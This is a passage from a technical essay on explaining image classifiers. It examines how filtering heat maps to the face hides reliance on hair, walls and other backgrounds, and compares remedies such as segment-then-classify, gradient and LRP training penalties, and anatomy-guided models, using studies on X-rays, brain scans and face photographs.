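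The result can be even stranger when some scores are negative. In the earlier example of a network that corrects for lighting, a pale patient in a dark room had a relevance of −2 on the cheek and +3 on the backdrop, which add up to the output of 1. Once the filter deletes the backdrop, the only remaining score counts against the label that the network correctly chose. To rescale −2 to the output of 1, the software would have to multiply it by −0.5, which would change the cheek from blue (negative) to red (positive).

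### Quality scores that go up by themselves

Filtering also undermines measures such as the inside share. If the inside share is measured over the same face mask that the filter used, it is always 1. The wall network's inside share rises from 0.20 to 1.00 without any change to the network or the explanation method.

The problem remains with a smaller target region. If only the eyes count as inside, filtering raises the wall network's inside share from 0.12 to 0.60 and the face network's from 0.57 to 0.60. The network that relies most on the wall gains the most, and the share no longer distinguishes the two networks. Anyone who reports an inside share should therefore calculate it before filtering.

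*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, classes such localisation scores as measures of plausibility because they test whether an explanation matches what people expect. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that these scores unfairly penalise a faithful explanation of a model that uses implausible features. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against testing faithfulness with human-made labels, since these reflect what people think a model should do.

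*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) cites the argument that checking whether an explanation looks reasonable tests the model's accuracy, not the explanation's faithfulness. If a filter hides relevance outside the face, this check doesn't test the model either, because the marks will be on the face whatever the model does.

Removing regions from the photograph is a better test. In a linear version of the wall network, replacing the eyes and mouth with the baseline lowers the output by 0.40, while replacing the background and hair lowers it by 1.60. The filtered map would fail this test because the regions it leaves blank have four times the effect of those it marks.

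### Leaving hair and ears off the list

Researchers can also narrow an explanation before calculating any scores. Doh, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues did this in *Bridging Human Concepts and Computer Vision for Explainable Face Verification* (2024) for networks that decide whether two photographs show the same person. They blacked out the same part in both photographs and measured how the similarity between them changed. This shows which parts of the two faces the network treats as similar.

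Doh and colleagues list 13 regions, including the background, but leave out hair and ears because their software for locating the parts didn't cover those two. They assumed that these areas were not very influential, citing earlier research in which removing the ears mattered less than removing the eyes. This may be right for ears, but it is less certain for hair, where Borsukiewicz and colleagues found some of the strongest pixels.

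The method cannot test the assumption because it does not score hair separately. Any hair left after cropping presumably counts as background. When Doh and colleagues ranked the regions over 200 celebrity photographs, a region labelled "B", apparently the background, came first for both networks. This may be partly because of the region's size, but any hair in it could also have contributed.

Their similarity maps also correct for size in a way that strongly favours small parts. They multiply the change in similarity by the inverse of the part's area in each of the two photographs, so the area counts twice. Suppose the background covers 40% of both pictures and an eye covers 2%. If removing the background lowers the similarity by 0.20 and removing the eye lowers it by 0.01, the calculation before final scaling is:

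| Region | Change in similarity | Divided by area once | Divided by area twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.20 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Eye | 0.01 | 0.5 | 25 |

The eye ends up with 20 times the background's score, although removing the background had 20 times the effect of removing the eye. Nothing has been deleted from this map, but a reader could draw the same wrong conclusion from it as from a filtered one.

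### Starting from chosen neurons

In *Focused LRP*, Seibold, Hilsmann and Eisert explain the decisions of their network for detecting morphed passport photographs, which blend two faces so that two people can share one document. Their method starts the explanation from 49 neurons in the layer just before the classifying part of the network, one for each cell of a 7 by 7 grid, instead of from the output neuron. For each cell, they picked the neuron that best separated morphed from genuine faces in the training data.

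The resulting map helps a border guard see where a photograph may contain traces of morphing. It can show these traces even when the network misclassifies the photograph as genuine. In one such case, the left eye had visible traces, but ordinary LRP assigned most of the relevance to the right eye. The focused LRP map made more sense for an inspector.

A developer may instead want to know why the network missed the morph. Focused LRP cannot show how the traces influenced that decision, because it skips the layers that combine the 49 neurons' signals with everything else. Seibold and colleagues tested this by replacing marked pixels with pixels from a genuine photograph. Focused LRP was best at finding pixels whose replacement reduced the activity of the neurons for morphing, but a plain gradient method was better at finding pixels whose replacement changed the network's decision.

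Focused LRP couldn't have revealed reliance on hair or walls here anyway, because the team had cropped the photographs to the inner face.

### Editing only the chosen segment

A counterfactual explanation shows how a picture would have to change to get a different label. In *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025) produce these explanations for photographs of birds and dogs by replacing cells in the network's internal grid with cells from pictures of another species or breed until the label changes. A segmentation model outlines the animal, and the method multiplies the attribution map by this outline, so it edits only cells on the animal.

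This method finds, for example, which change to a bird would make the network call it a different species. On bird photographs, a ResNet-50 changed its label after 3.0 edits on average, compared with 3.2 with an earlier method. But if the network recognised a gull partly by the sea, these edits would never show it.

One of the team's quality scores measures how often the edited cells contain a known body point, such as the beak. Adding the outline raised the score from 53.9% to 57.6% for one older editing method and from 64.5% to 64.9% for another. At least part of these increases is automatic, because the outline prevents edits in the sky or on a branch.

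The number of successful counterfactuals fell from 4,407 to 3,577 in a stricter version that also ranked the cells of the replacement pictures. For some photographs, no permitted edit changed the label. This could mean that the network relies on something outside the animal, or that the list of permitted edits was too short.

*Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2024) makes the best argument for limiting edits. It shows an unrestricted edit that switched the classifier's label from jay to bulbul by changing the bird's head and feathers, the branch and even the copyright caption, so nobody could tell which change mattered. If an image generator changes only the head and the label switches, the new head must be the cause.

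This shows that changing the head is enough to switch the label, but the network may have relied on something else in the original photograph. In tests with three pairs of similar animals, edits limited to the animal switched about 99% of labels. Edits within arbitrary shapes covering 10 to 20% of the picture still switched 88 to 97%. A generator guided by the classifier can apparently find a convincing change almost anywhere. A network that predicts pain mainly from the wall might still switch to "pain" if the generator painted a strong enough grimace.

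Unlike a filter on a heat map, this method can also be applied to the background. Sobieski and colleagues let users draw the region to be edited, so a tester could edit only the wall behind the patient.

### Printing the hidden share

A simple response to the main objection is to print the percentage of hidden relevance beside the filtered map. The wall network's map would then be labelled "80% of relevance not shown" and the face network's "5% of relevance not shown", so the two would no longer look alike.

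The note should give separate figures for hair and background, because they need different tests. Readers also need to know what hidden share is normal for the network and the explanation method. For example, a hidden share of 30% would not be worrying for the transformer that Lee and colleagues tested.

Negative relevance also needs care. The table shows the share of relevance that is hidden for the network that corrects for lighting, first counting only positive scores and then counting the absolute values of all scores.

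| Room | Cheek | Backdrop | Hidden share, positive only | Hidden share, all relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | +4 | −3 | 0% | 43% |
| Average | +1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Dark | −2 | +3 | 100% | 60% |

The positive share changes from 0% to 100% even though the network applies the same rule in every room. The share of all relevance is more informative, but it still depends on the photograph, so a developer would need to measure it on many photographs.

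The map should also show where the filter acted. Finzel notes that highlights on an image cannot directly express that something is absent. On a filtered map, a wall could be blank because it had no relevance or because the software removed its relevance. Grey hatching over the hidden regions would distinguish these cases, much as Lai and colleagues kept the greyed-out words visible.

Nobody appears to have tested whether people take such a note into account. A vivid red mark on the eyes may make a stronger impression than a percentage below the picture. Finzel recommends interfaces that let people move between levels of detail, and a button that restores the full map would fit that advice. The objection would then be much weaker for readers who use the button.

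### How much harm the filter does for each cause

Filtering does the least harm when relevance on the wall is an artefact of the explanation method. The network doesn't use the wall, so deleting that relevance removes an error. But the remaining scores may still be wrong. Suppose a network relies equally on the eyes and the mouth, but Grad-CAM's coarse grid leaves only 56% of the eyes' relevance on the eyes and 80% of the mouth's relevance on the mouth, which is wider. After filtering and rescaling, the eyes get 0.28/0.68 = 41% and the mouth gets 59%. A better explanation method would fix both errors.

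When the wall is a suppressor, filtering it out prevents readers from misinterpreting it but also hides the network's dependence on it. That dependence matters little to a nurse in the original hospital, but the person who installs the software elsewhere needs to know about it.

Filtering does the most harm when the network uses a shortcut, because it hides the region that explains the network's mistakes. Even a network that relies on the pillow could produce filtered maps with clearly marked eyes and mouths.

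A developer therefore has to swap backdrops or run similar tests to find out whether a filter is safe, and needs the full map to choose which regions to test. If the software filters every map from the start, the developer may never see a reason to test the backdrop.

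## Does it work better to remove hair and background from the image or from training?

Unlike filtering the heat map, two other remedies change the classifier itself. One erases hair and background from every photograph before the classifier receives it. The other keeps the photographs whole but penalizes relevance on those regions during training. With either remedy, the heat maps may look better even if the model still uses information from those regions.

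### Erasing the region first

The first remedy uses two networks in a row. One network draws a mask M, with 1 for pixels to keep and 0 for pixels to erase, and the other classifies the masked picture:

prediction = f(M · x)

*Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models* (2023) applies this to photographs of birds and calls it early masking. Multiplying the background by zero turns it black, so its colours can't reach the classifier.

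In *Impact of lung segmentation on the diagnosis and explanation of COVID-19*, Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2020) trained three standard networks on whole chest X-rays and again on versions that showed only the lungs. The X-rays came from people with COVID-19, other kinds of pneumonia, or healthy lungs. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Network | COVID-19, whole X-ray | COVID-19, lungs only | All classes, whole X-ray | All classes, lungs only |
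|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

Every network did worse without the area around the lungs. Heat maps suggest one reason. For the networks trained on whole X-rays, they often highlighted the upper corners, where hospitals print notes. Many COVID-19 patients were too ill to stand, so staff used portable machines, which add the words "AP Portable" to the image. Teixeira and colleagues suspect that the networks had learned to use such marks. If so, some of the lost accuracy came from the marks rather than from signs of disease, but the experiment doesn't measure how much.

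To test the lungs-only networks on new data, the team trained them on COVID-19 images from one collection and tested them on images from others, then did the reverse. The best network's average F1 was 0.74. They didn't repeat this test with whole X-rays, so the score doesn't show whether segmentation helped.

Another test measured how well networks could identify an X-ray's source after segmentation. Of the 503 COVID-19 images, 418 came from one collection, while 1,000 of the 1,016 healthy ones came from another, so a network that recognises the collection can often predict the diagnosis. When the team trained networks to identify the collection, the best average F1 for these two collections was 0.93 with whole X-rays and 0.78 with lungs only. The networks may have recognised the disease instead of the source, since the two overlap so much. But differences in contrast or sharpness would also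 affect the lungs, and masking the rest of the image cannot remove them.

The heat maps of the lungs-only networks mostly marked the lungs, as expected when the rest of the image is black. But one of the networks often marked the black area when it predicted other kinds of pneumonia. This could be an artefact of the explanation method, or the network may have used the outline of the mask.

### When the cut gives the answer away

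The outline left after removing the background can carry a lot of information. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) studied skull-stripping, a common step in preparing brain scans in which software erases the skull and everything else around the brain. They used 990 scans of people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 of healthy people of similar age and sex.

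To find out what the networks used, the researchers also converted the scans to black and white at three brightness thresholds, which removes the contrast between grey and white matter. They then tested the networks on scans from two Austrian studies. The table shows the networks' accuracy.

| Training and test scans | Original collection | Austrian scans |
|---|---|---|
| Skull kept, original greys | 71.1% | 72.3% |
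| Skull removed, original greys | 81.6% | 72.9% |
| Skull removed, black and white, low threshold | 78.1% | 58.5% |
| Skull removed, black and white, middle threshold | 79.6% | 52.2% |
| Skull removed, black and white, high threshold | 81.6% | about 68% |

Removing the skull raised accuracy by ten points on the original collection but by less than one point on the Austrian scans. At the low threshold, a scan without the skull is little more than a filled outline of the brain, yet it was enough for 78% accuracy on the original collection. The AUC at that threshold was 0.78 without the skull and 0.63 with it. Removing the skull had therefore made information about the brain's outline much easier to use.

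It is debatable whether this counts as a shortcut, because Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain and doctors measure brain volume for that reason. Tinauer and colleagues call it a shortcut because the networks relied on volume and contours instead of changes within the tissue. The Austrian results are stronger evidence of a problem, because skull removal shifted the measured brain volumes in those scans, relative to the original collection, by different amounts for patients and healthy people. But some of that difference may come from the Austrian data, since the patients and healthy people belonged to separate studies.

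One way a mask can reveal the label is through the true shape of what it removes. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) tested this by hiding the object to be recognised. For objects with distinctive shapes, such as sunglasses and obelisks, accuracy fell much less with a black or grey fill than with a masking method designed not to reveal the shape. In a portrait, blacking out the hair still shows its length and where the fringe ends.

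The second is through segmentation errors that are more common in one class. Suppose a face parser mistakes deep wrinkles between the brows for hair and blacks out a small patch there in 40% of photographs with pain and 10% of those without. If the two classes are equally common, a classifier that uses only the patch is right in (40% + 90%)/2 = 65% of photographs. If someone later installs a better parser, the patch disappears and the classifier gets worse, even though the patients and camera are the same.

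Cropping to a rectangle hides the exact outline but leaves some background. In *The Effects of Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2020), using the mask to crop the picture improved recognition of one type of lesion, but erasing the entire background made overall results significantly worse.

### Giving each part its own input

A model can also keep hair and background as separate inputs. *DisFace3DNet* (Rao, Luximon and Zhang, 2026) does this to predict a face's average attractiveness rating. Software reconstructs the face in three dimensions and separates its shape, skin, lighting, expression and pose, while a face parser supplies the hair and background. Seven small networks each turn one of these inputs into a score, and the prediction is a constant plus the weighted sum of the scores.

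This shows how much the background contributed without a heat map, because its contribution is one term in the sum. Across 5,500 photographs, hair accounted for 20.9% of the variation in the seven terms and background for 10.7%. Within the four groups, however, the background's share was only 6.0% for Asian men, 4.0% for Asian women, 0.9% for white men and 0.8% for white women. Much of its overall effect therefore came from differences between the groups, which a heat map of a single face would not reveal. The reason may be that the groups' photographs had different kinds of backdrop.

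The model's predictions correlated at 0.890 with human ratings, compared with 0.937 for a strong model without these restrictions. Adding up separate scores accounted for little of the gap, since a version with the same inputs and one ordinary output reached only 0.893. All the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, so the model's accuracy on photographs from other collections is unknown.

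The separation is also incomplete, so the "hair" and "background" scores may contain some information about the face. The hair input is black wherever there is no hair, which may reveal part of the face's outline. The background input is 15 numbers, including the background's area and its contrast with the skin.

### A penalty during training

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, left the images intact and changed the loss. For one photograph, leaving out a small term that limits the network's weights, their loss is

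loss = −ln p + λ · Σ Aᵢ · (∂L/∂xᵢ)²

The first term is the ordinary loss. In the second, Aᵢ is 1 for pixels in the nuisance region and 0 elsewhere, and L is the sum of the log probabilities of all classes. The derivative measures how strongly a small change in a pixel would affect the prediction. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Ross and colleagues recommend choosing it so that the two terms are similar in size.

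Suppose the wall behind a patient is a single input and the only classes are "pain" and "no pain". One network uses the wall and gives the correct label a probability of 0.9. Each unit of wall brightness raises that label's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 2. The derivative of L is then (1 − 2 · 0.9) · 2 = −1.6, which squares to 2.56. A second network uses only the brows and gives the correct label a probability of 0.8.

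| Network | Ordinary loss | Squared gradient on the wall | Loss with λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the wall | 0.105 | 2.56 | 0.361 |
| Uses only the brows | 0.223 | 0 | 0.223 |

Training would favour the first network without the penalty, but it favours the second for any λ above about 0.046, even though the second gives the right answer a lower probability.

Ross and colleagues chose a penalty over deletion because even masks drawn by people may be imprecise. If a mask covers part of a brow by mistake, the penalty discourages the network from using those pixels but leaves them in the image. It also avoids creating a blacked-out area whose outline reveals the shape of what was removed.

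One test of the method used handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square depended on the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. An ordinary network was right on 99.6% of the training pictures but only 55% of the test pictures, compared with 96% on test digits without squares. Adding the penalty overcame this problem.

The method assumes that the explanation is faithful, as Ross and colleagues acknowledge, but a gradient only describes the effect of very small changes. Suppose a network's output stops changing once enough of a pillow is visible, like the flat-curve function in the first section. The penalty is then zero, although removing the pillow would change the output. Training could therefore reduce the penalty by flattening the network's response around the training pictures, and a gradient map would be blank on the pillow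 even though the network still depended on it.

### Did reliance fall, or only the heat map?

In *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024) replaced the gradients with LRP. For every training picture, their method computes an LRP map, uses a mask to find the background, and penalises the size of the relevance there, positive or negative. The resulting classifier, ISNet, takes whole pictures after training and needs no masks or heat maps.

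*Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) argues that reducing the background's relevance also restricts its influence on the output, because LRP traces influence from layer to layer. It adds that the version of LRP it uses suppresses noise, which makes training very deep networks more stable than with gradient times input.

To check whether ISNet ignores the background, Bassi and colleagues added a circle, square or triangle that matched the label to the background of the training images. They then tested the networks on images with the same shapes, with no shapes, and with shapes that matched the wrong label. The table shows the average F1 on celebrity photographs for the labels smiling, rosy cheeks and high cheekbones. GAIN is an older method that trains a network using its Grad-CAM maps.

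| Method | Same shapes | No shapes | Misleading shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.974 | 0.641 | 0.398 |
| GAIN | 0.886 | 0.773 | 0.633 |
| Gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.794 | 0.770 | 0.557 |
| Segment, then classify | 0.794 | 0.794 | 0.794 |
| ISNet | 0.807 | 0.807 | 0.807 |

The last column works like a backdrop swap, so it measures reliance without using a heat map. The gradient penalty reduced reliance on the shapes but didn't eliminate it. Segmentation and ISNet both eliminated it, and the gap between them is within the margin of error. An ordinary classifier trained without planted shapes scored 0.802, so neither method lost noticeable accuracy.

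The two remedies differed more on chest X-rays, where the test images came from places that had supplied no training images. When the test images had no planted shapes, ISNet scored 0.775, segment-then-classify scored 0.619, and an ordinary classifier trained without the shapes scored 0.546. Bassi and colleagues also report that, without planted shapes in the data, ISNet was significantly better than every other method they tried at detecting COVID-19 and tuberculosis in images from new sources.

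On this evidence, training the classifier to ignore the background works at least as well as cutting the background out of the image. It may work better on unfamiliar images, possibly because a separate segmentation network also has to process those images and passes its errors to the classifier. But the comparison comes from the team that designed ISNet, and the planted shapes were simple and lay entirely in the background. Neither method would remove a cue that also covers the face, such as a yellow tint that one hospital's camera gives every picture.

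### Building anatomy into the model

A third approach neither deletes nor penalises anything. Chang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL*, applied it to scans that show the layers of the retina in cross-section. They first trained a network to outline these layers. Its encoder condenses the scan into features that help to recognise disease, and its decoder restores the fine detail needed to draw boundaries. They then trained a disease classifier on a mixture of the two:

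features = α · encoder + (1 − α) · decoder

Training sets α between 0 and 1. The explanation method, usually Grad-CAM, stays the same.

On hospital scans for diabetic macular oedema, a swelling of the retina, 81.6% of the relevance fell inside the retina, compared with 45.3% for a version of the model that used only the encoder. The two versions were almost equally accurate, with AUCs of 97.8% and 97.7%, and the best competing model reached 98.1%.

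The higher share doesn't show that the classifier used the background less. Grad-CAM can draw a map from any layer, and the 81.6% comes from the layer that combines the two sets of features. In other layers, the share ranged from 11.8% to 62.8% for the same model, scans and predictions. The team trained the decoder's features to outline the retina, so a map drawn from them will tend to follow it too. But a feature on the retina can contain information from the surrounding area.

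Tests that altered the scans gave mixed results. Removing the highest-ranked pixels reduced the full model's confidence more than the encoder-only version's (scores of 54.3% and 74.0%, where lower is better). Restoring those pixels to a blurred scan helped the full model less (63.6% and 75.1%, where higher is better). Chang and colleagues acknowledge that relevance inside the retina doesn't prove that the model found the right signs of disease. Swapping the area outside the retina between scans would test the model's reliance on the background more directly.

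*Improving Facial Attribute Prediction using Semantic Segmentation* (Kalayeh, Gong and Shah, 2017) introduced an early form of this approach for faces, called segmentation-based pooling. The network averages its last feature maps separately within seven regions (background, hair, skin, eyes, brows, mouth and nose) instead of over the whole picture. It computes a score for each attribute from each region, then combines the scores with learned weights, so "smiling" can depend mainly on the mouth and "black hair" on the hair.

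On celebrity photographs with 40 attributes, this lowered the error rate from 9.14% to 8.33%, and adding a similar step in earlier layers lowered it to 8.20%. Supplying the masks as extra input hardly helped (9.13%). The learned weights also show which region the model gives most weight to for each attribute. For sideburns and necklaces, these were unexpected regions, and for "blond hair" it was not the hair. Kalayeh and colleagues suspect that their face parser was less reliable on light hair.

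### What the masks cost

Segment-then-classify needs a mask for every picture, even after training, so it must run two networks each time. Teixeira and colleagues used 1,645 X-rays with masks to train and test their segmentation network. They made 205 of these masks themselves by repeatedly checking the network's output and redrawing the masks it got wrong.

A training penalty needs masks only during training, and perhaps not for every image. In an experiment with tiny coloured images, Ross and colleagues needed masks for about 1,000 images, or 5% of the dataset, to make a network switch from one rule to another. When they included some masked examples in every training step, 50 masks were enough. Real photographs will probably need more, because the region the model should ignore varies in shape and position.

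Existing tools can reduce the labelling work. For photographs of dogs, Bassi and colleagues used a general segmentation model to turn boxes around the animals into outlines. SAIL learned the retinal layers from two public collections with 316 labelled scans in total. In *Model Guidance via Explanations Turns Image Classifiers into Segmentation Models*, Yu, Franzen and colleagues (2024) trained LRP maps to match object outlines with as few as one labelled picture per class, although their aim was to segment images. Their classifiers did not lose accuracy, whereas earlier research had found that training heat maps to fall on the object tended to reduce it.

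Ready-made face parsers make it easy to mask portraits, but the masks may be inaccurate. When Kalayeh and colleagues tested their parser, its regions overlapped with the correct ones by 89% for the background, 48% for hair and 31% for eyebrows. Such masks might remove parts of the eyebrows from the images a classifier receives. Newer parsers are probably better, but a developer should check them on images of the patients who will use the system.

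### When the removed region was useful

Neither remedy takes into account why a region helps. In the earlier pallor example, the cheek's brightness is z + d, where z shows whether the patient is pale and d is the lighting, and the backdrop's brightness is d. Suppose a network subtracts w times the backdrop from the cheek. Its output is z + (1 − w)d. If training uses the squared error as its ordinary loss and d has a standard deviation of 3, the average loss with the penalty is

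9(1 − w)² + λw²

This is lowest when w = 9/(9 + λ).

| Penalty λ | Weight w on the backdrop | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.9 | almost 100% |
| 9 | 0.5 | 75% |
| 81 | 0.1 | 64% |
| Backdrop erased | 0 | 63% |

A weak penalty leaves the lighting correction almost intact, while a strong one does nearly as much damage as erasing the backdrop. No value of λ can separate a suppressor from a shortcut, because the formula only balances how much the region lowers the loss against how strongly the network uses it. Under a weak penalty, the network would also keep using a shortcut such as a pillow if it lowered the loss enough.

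Giving up the correction can still be worthwhile if conditions change. With walls 3 units darker, as in the earlier example, the network that subtracts the backdrop would be right only half the time, while the one that uses only the cheek would still be right 63% of the time. It would be better to correct the lighting separately. DisFace3DNet does something similar when it estimates the skin's own colour and the lighting as separate inputs, though Rao and colleagues didn't test whether this helps to detect pallor.

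If the region contains legitimate evidence, removing it can lower accuracy without making the model more trustworthy. The skin around a lesion may help with the diagnosis, which could be one reason erasing it worsened the results in *The Effects of Skin Lesion Segmentation*. In *On Symbiosis of Attribute Prediction and Semantic Segmentation*, Kalayeh and Shah (2019) give the example of a dog leaping towards a frisbee. A person who saw only the dog might say it is running, but the frisbee and the gap above the ground show that it is catching something. Their model therefore learns how to use each region during training instead of following a rule fixed in advance. This keeps useful context, but the network can still rely on irrelevant objects, such as a pillow.
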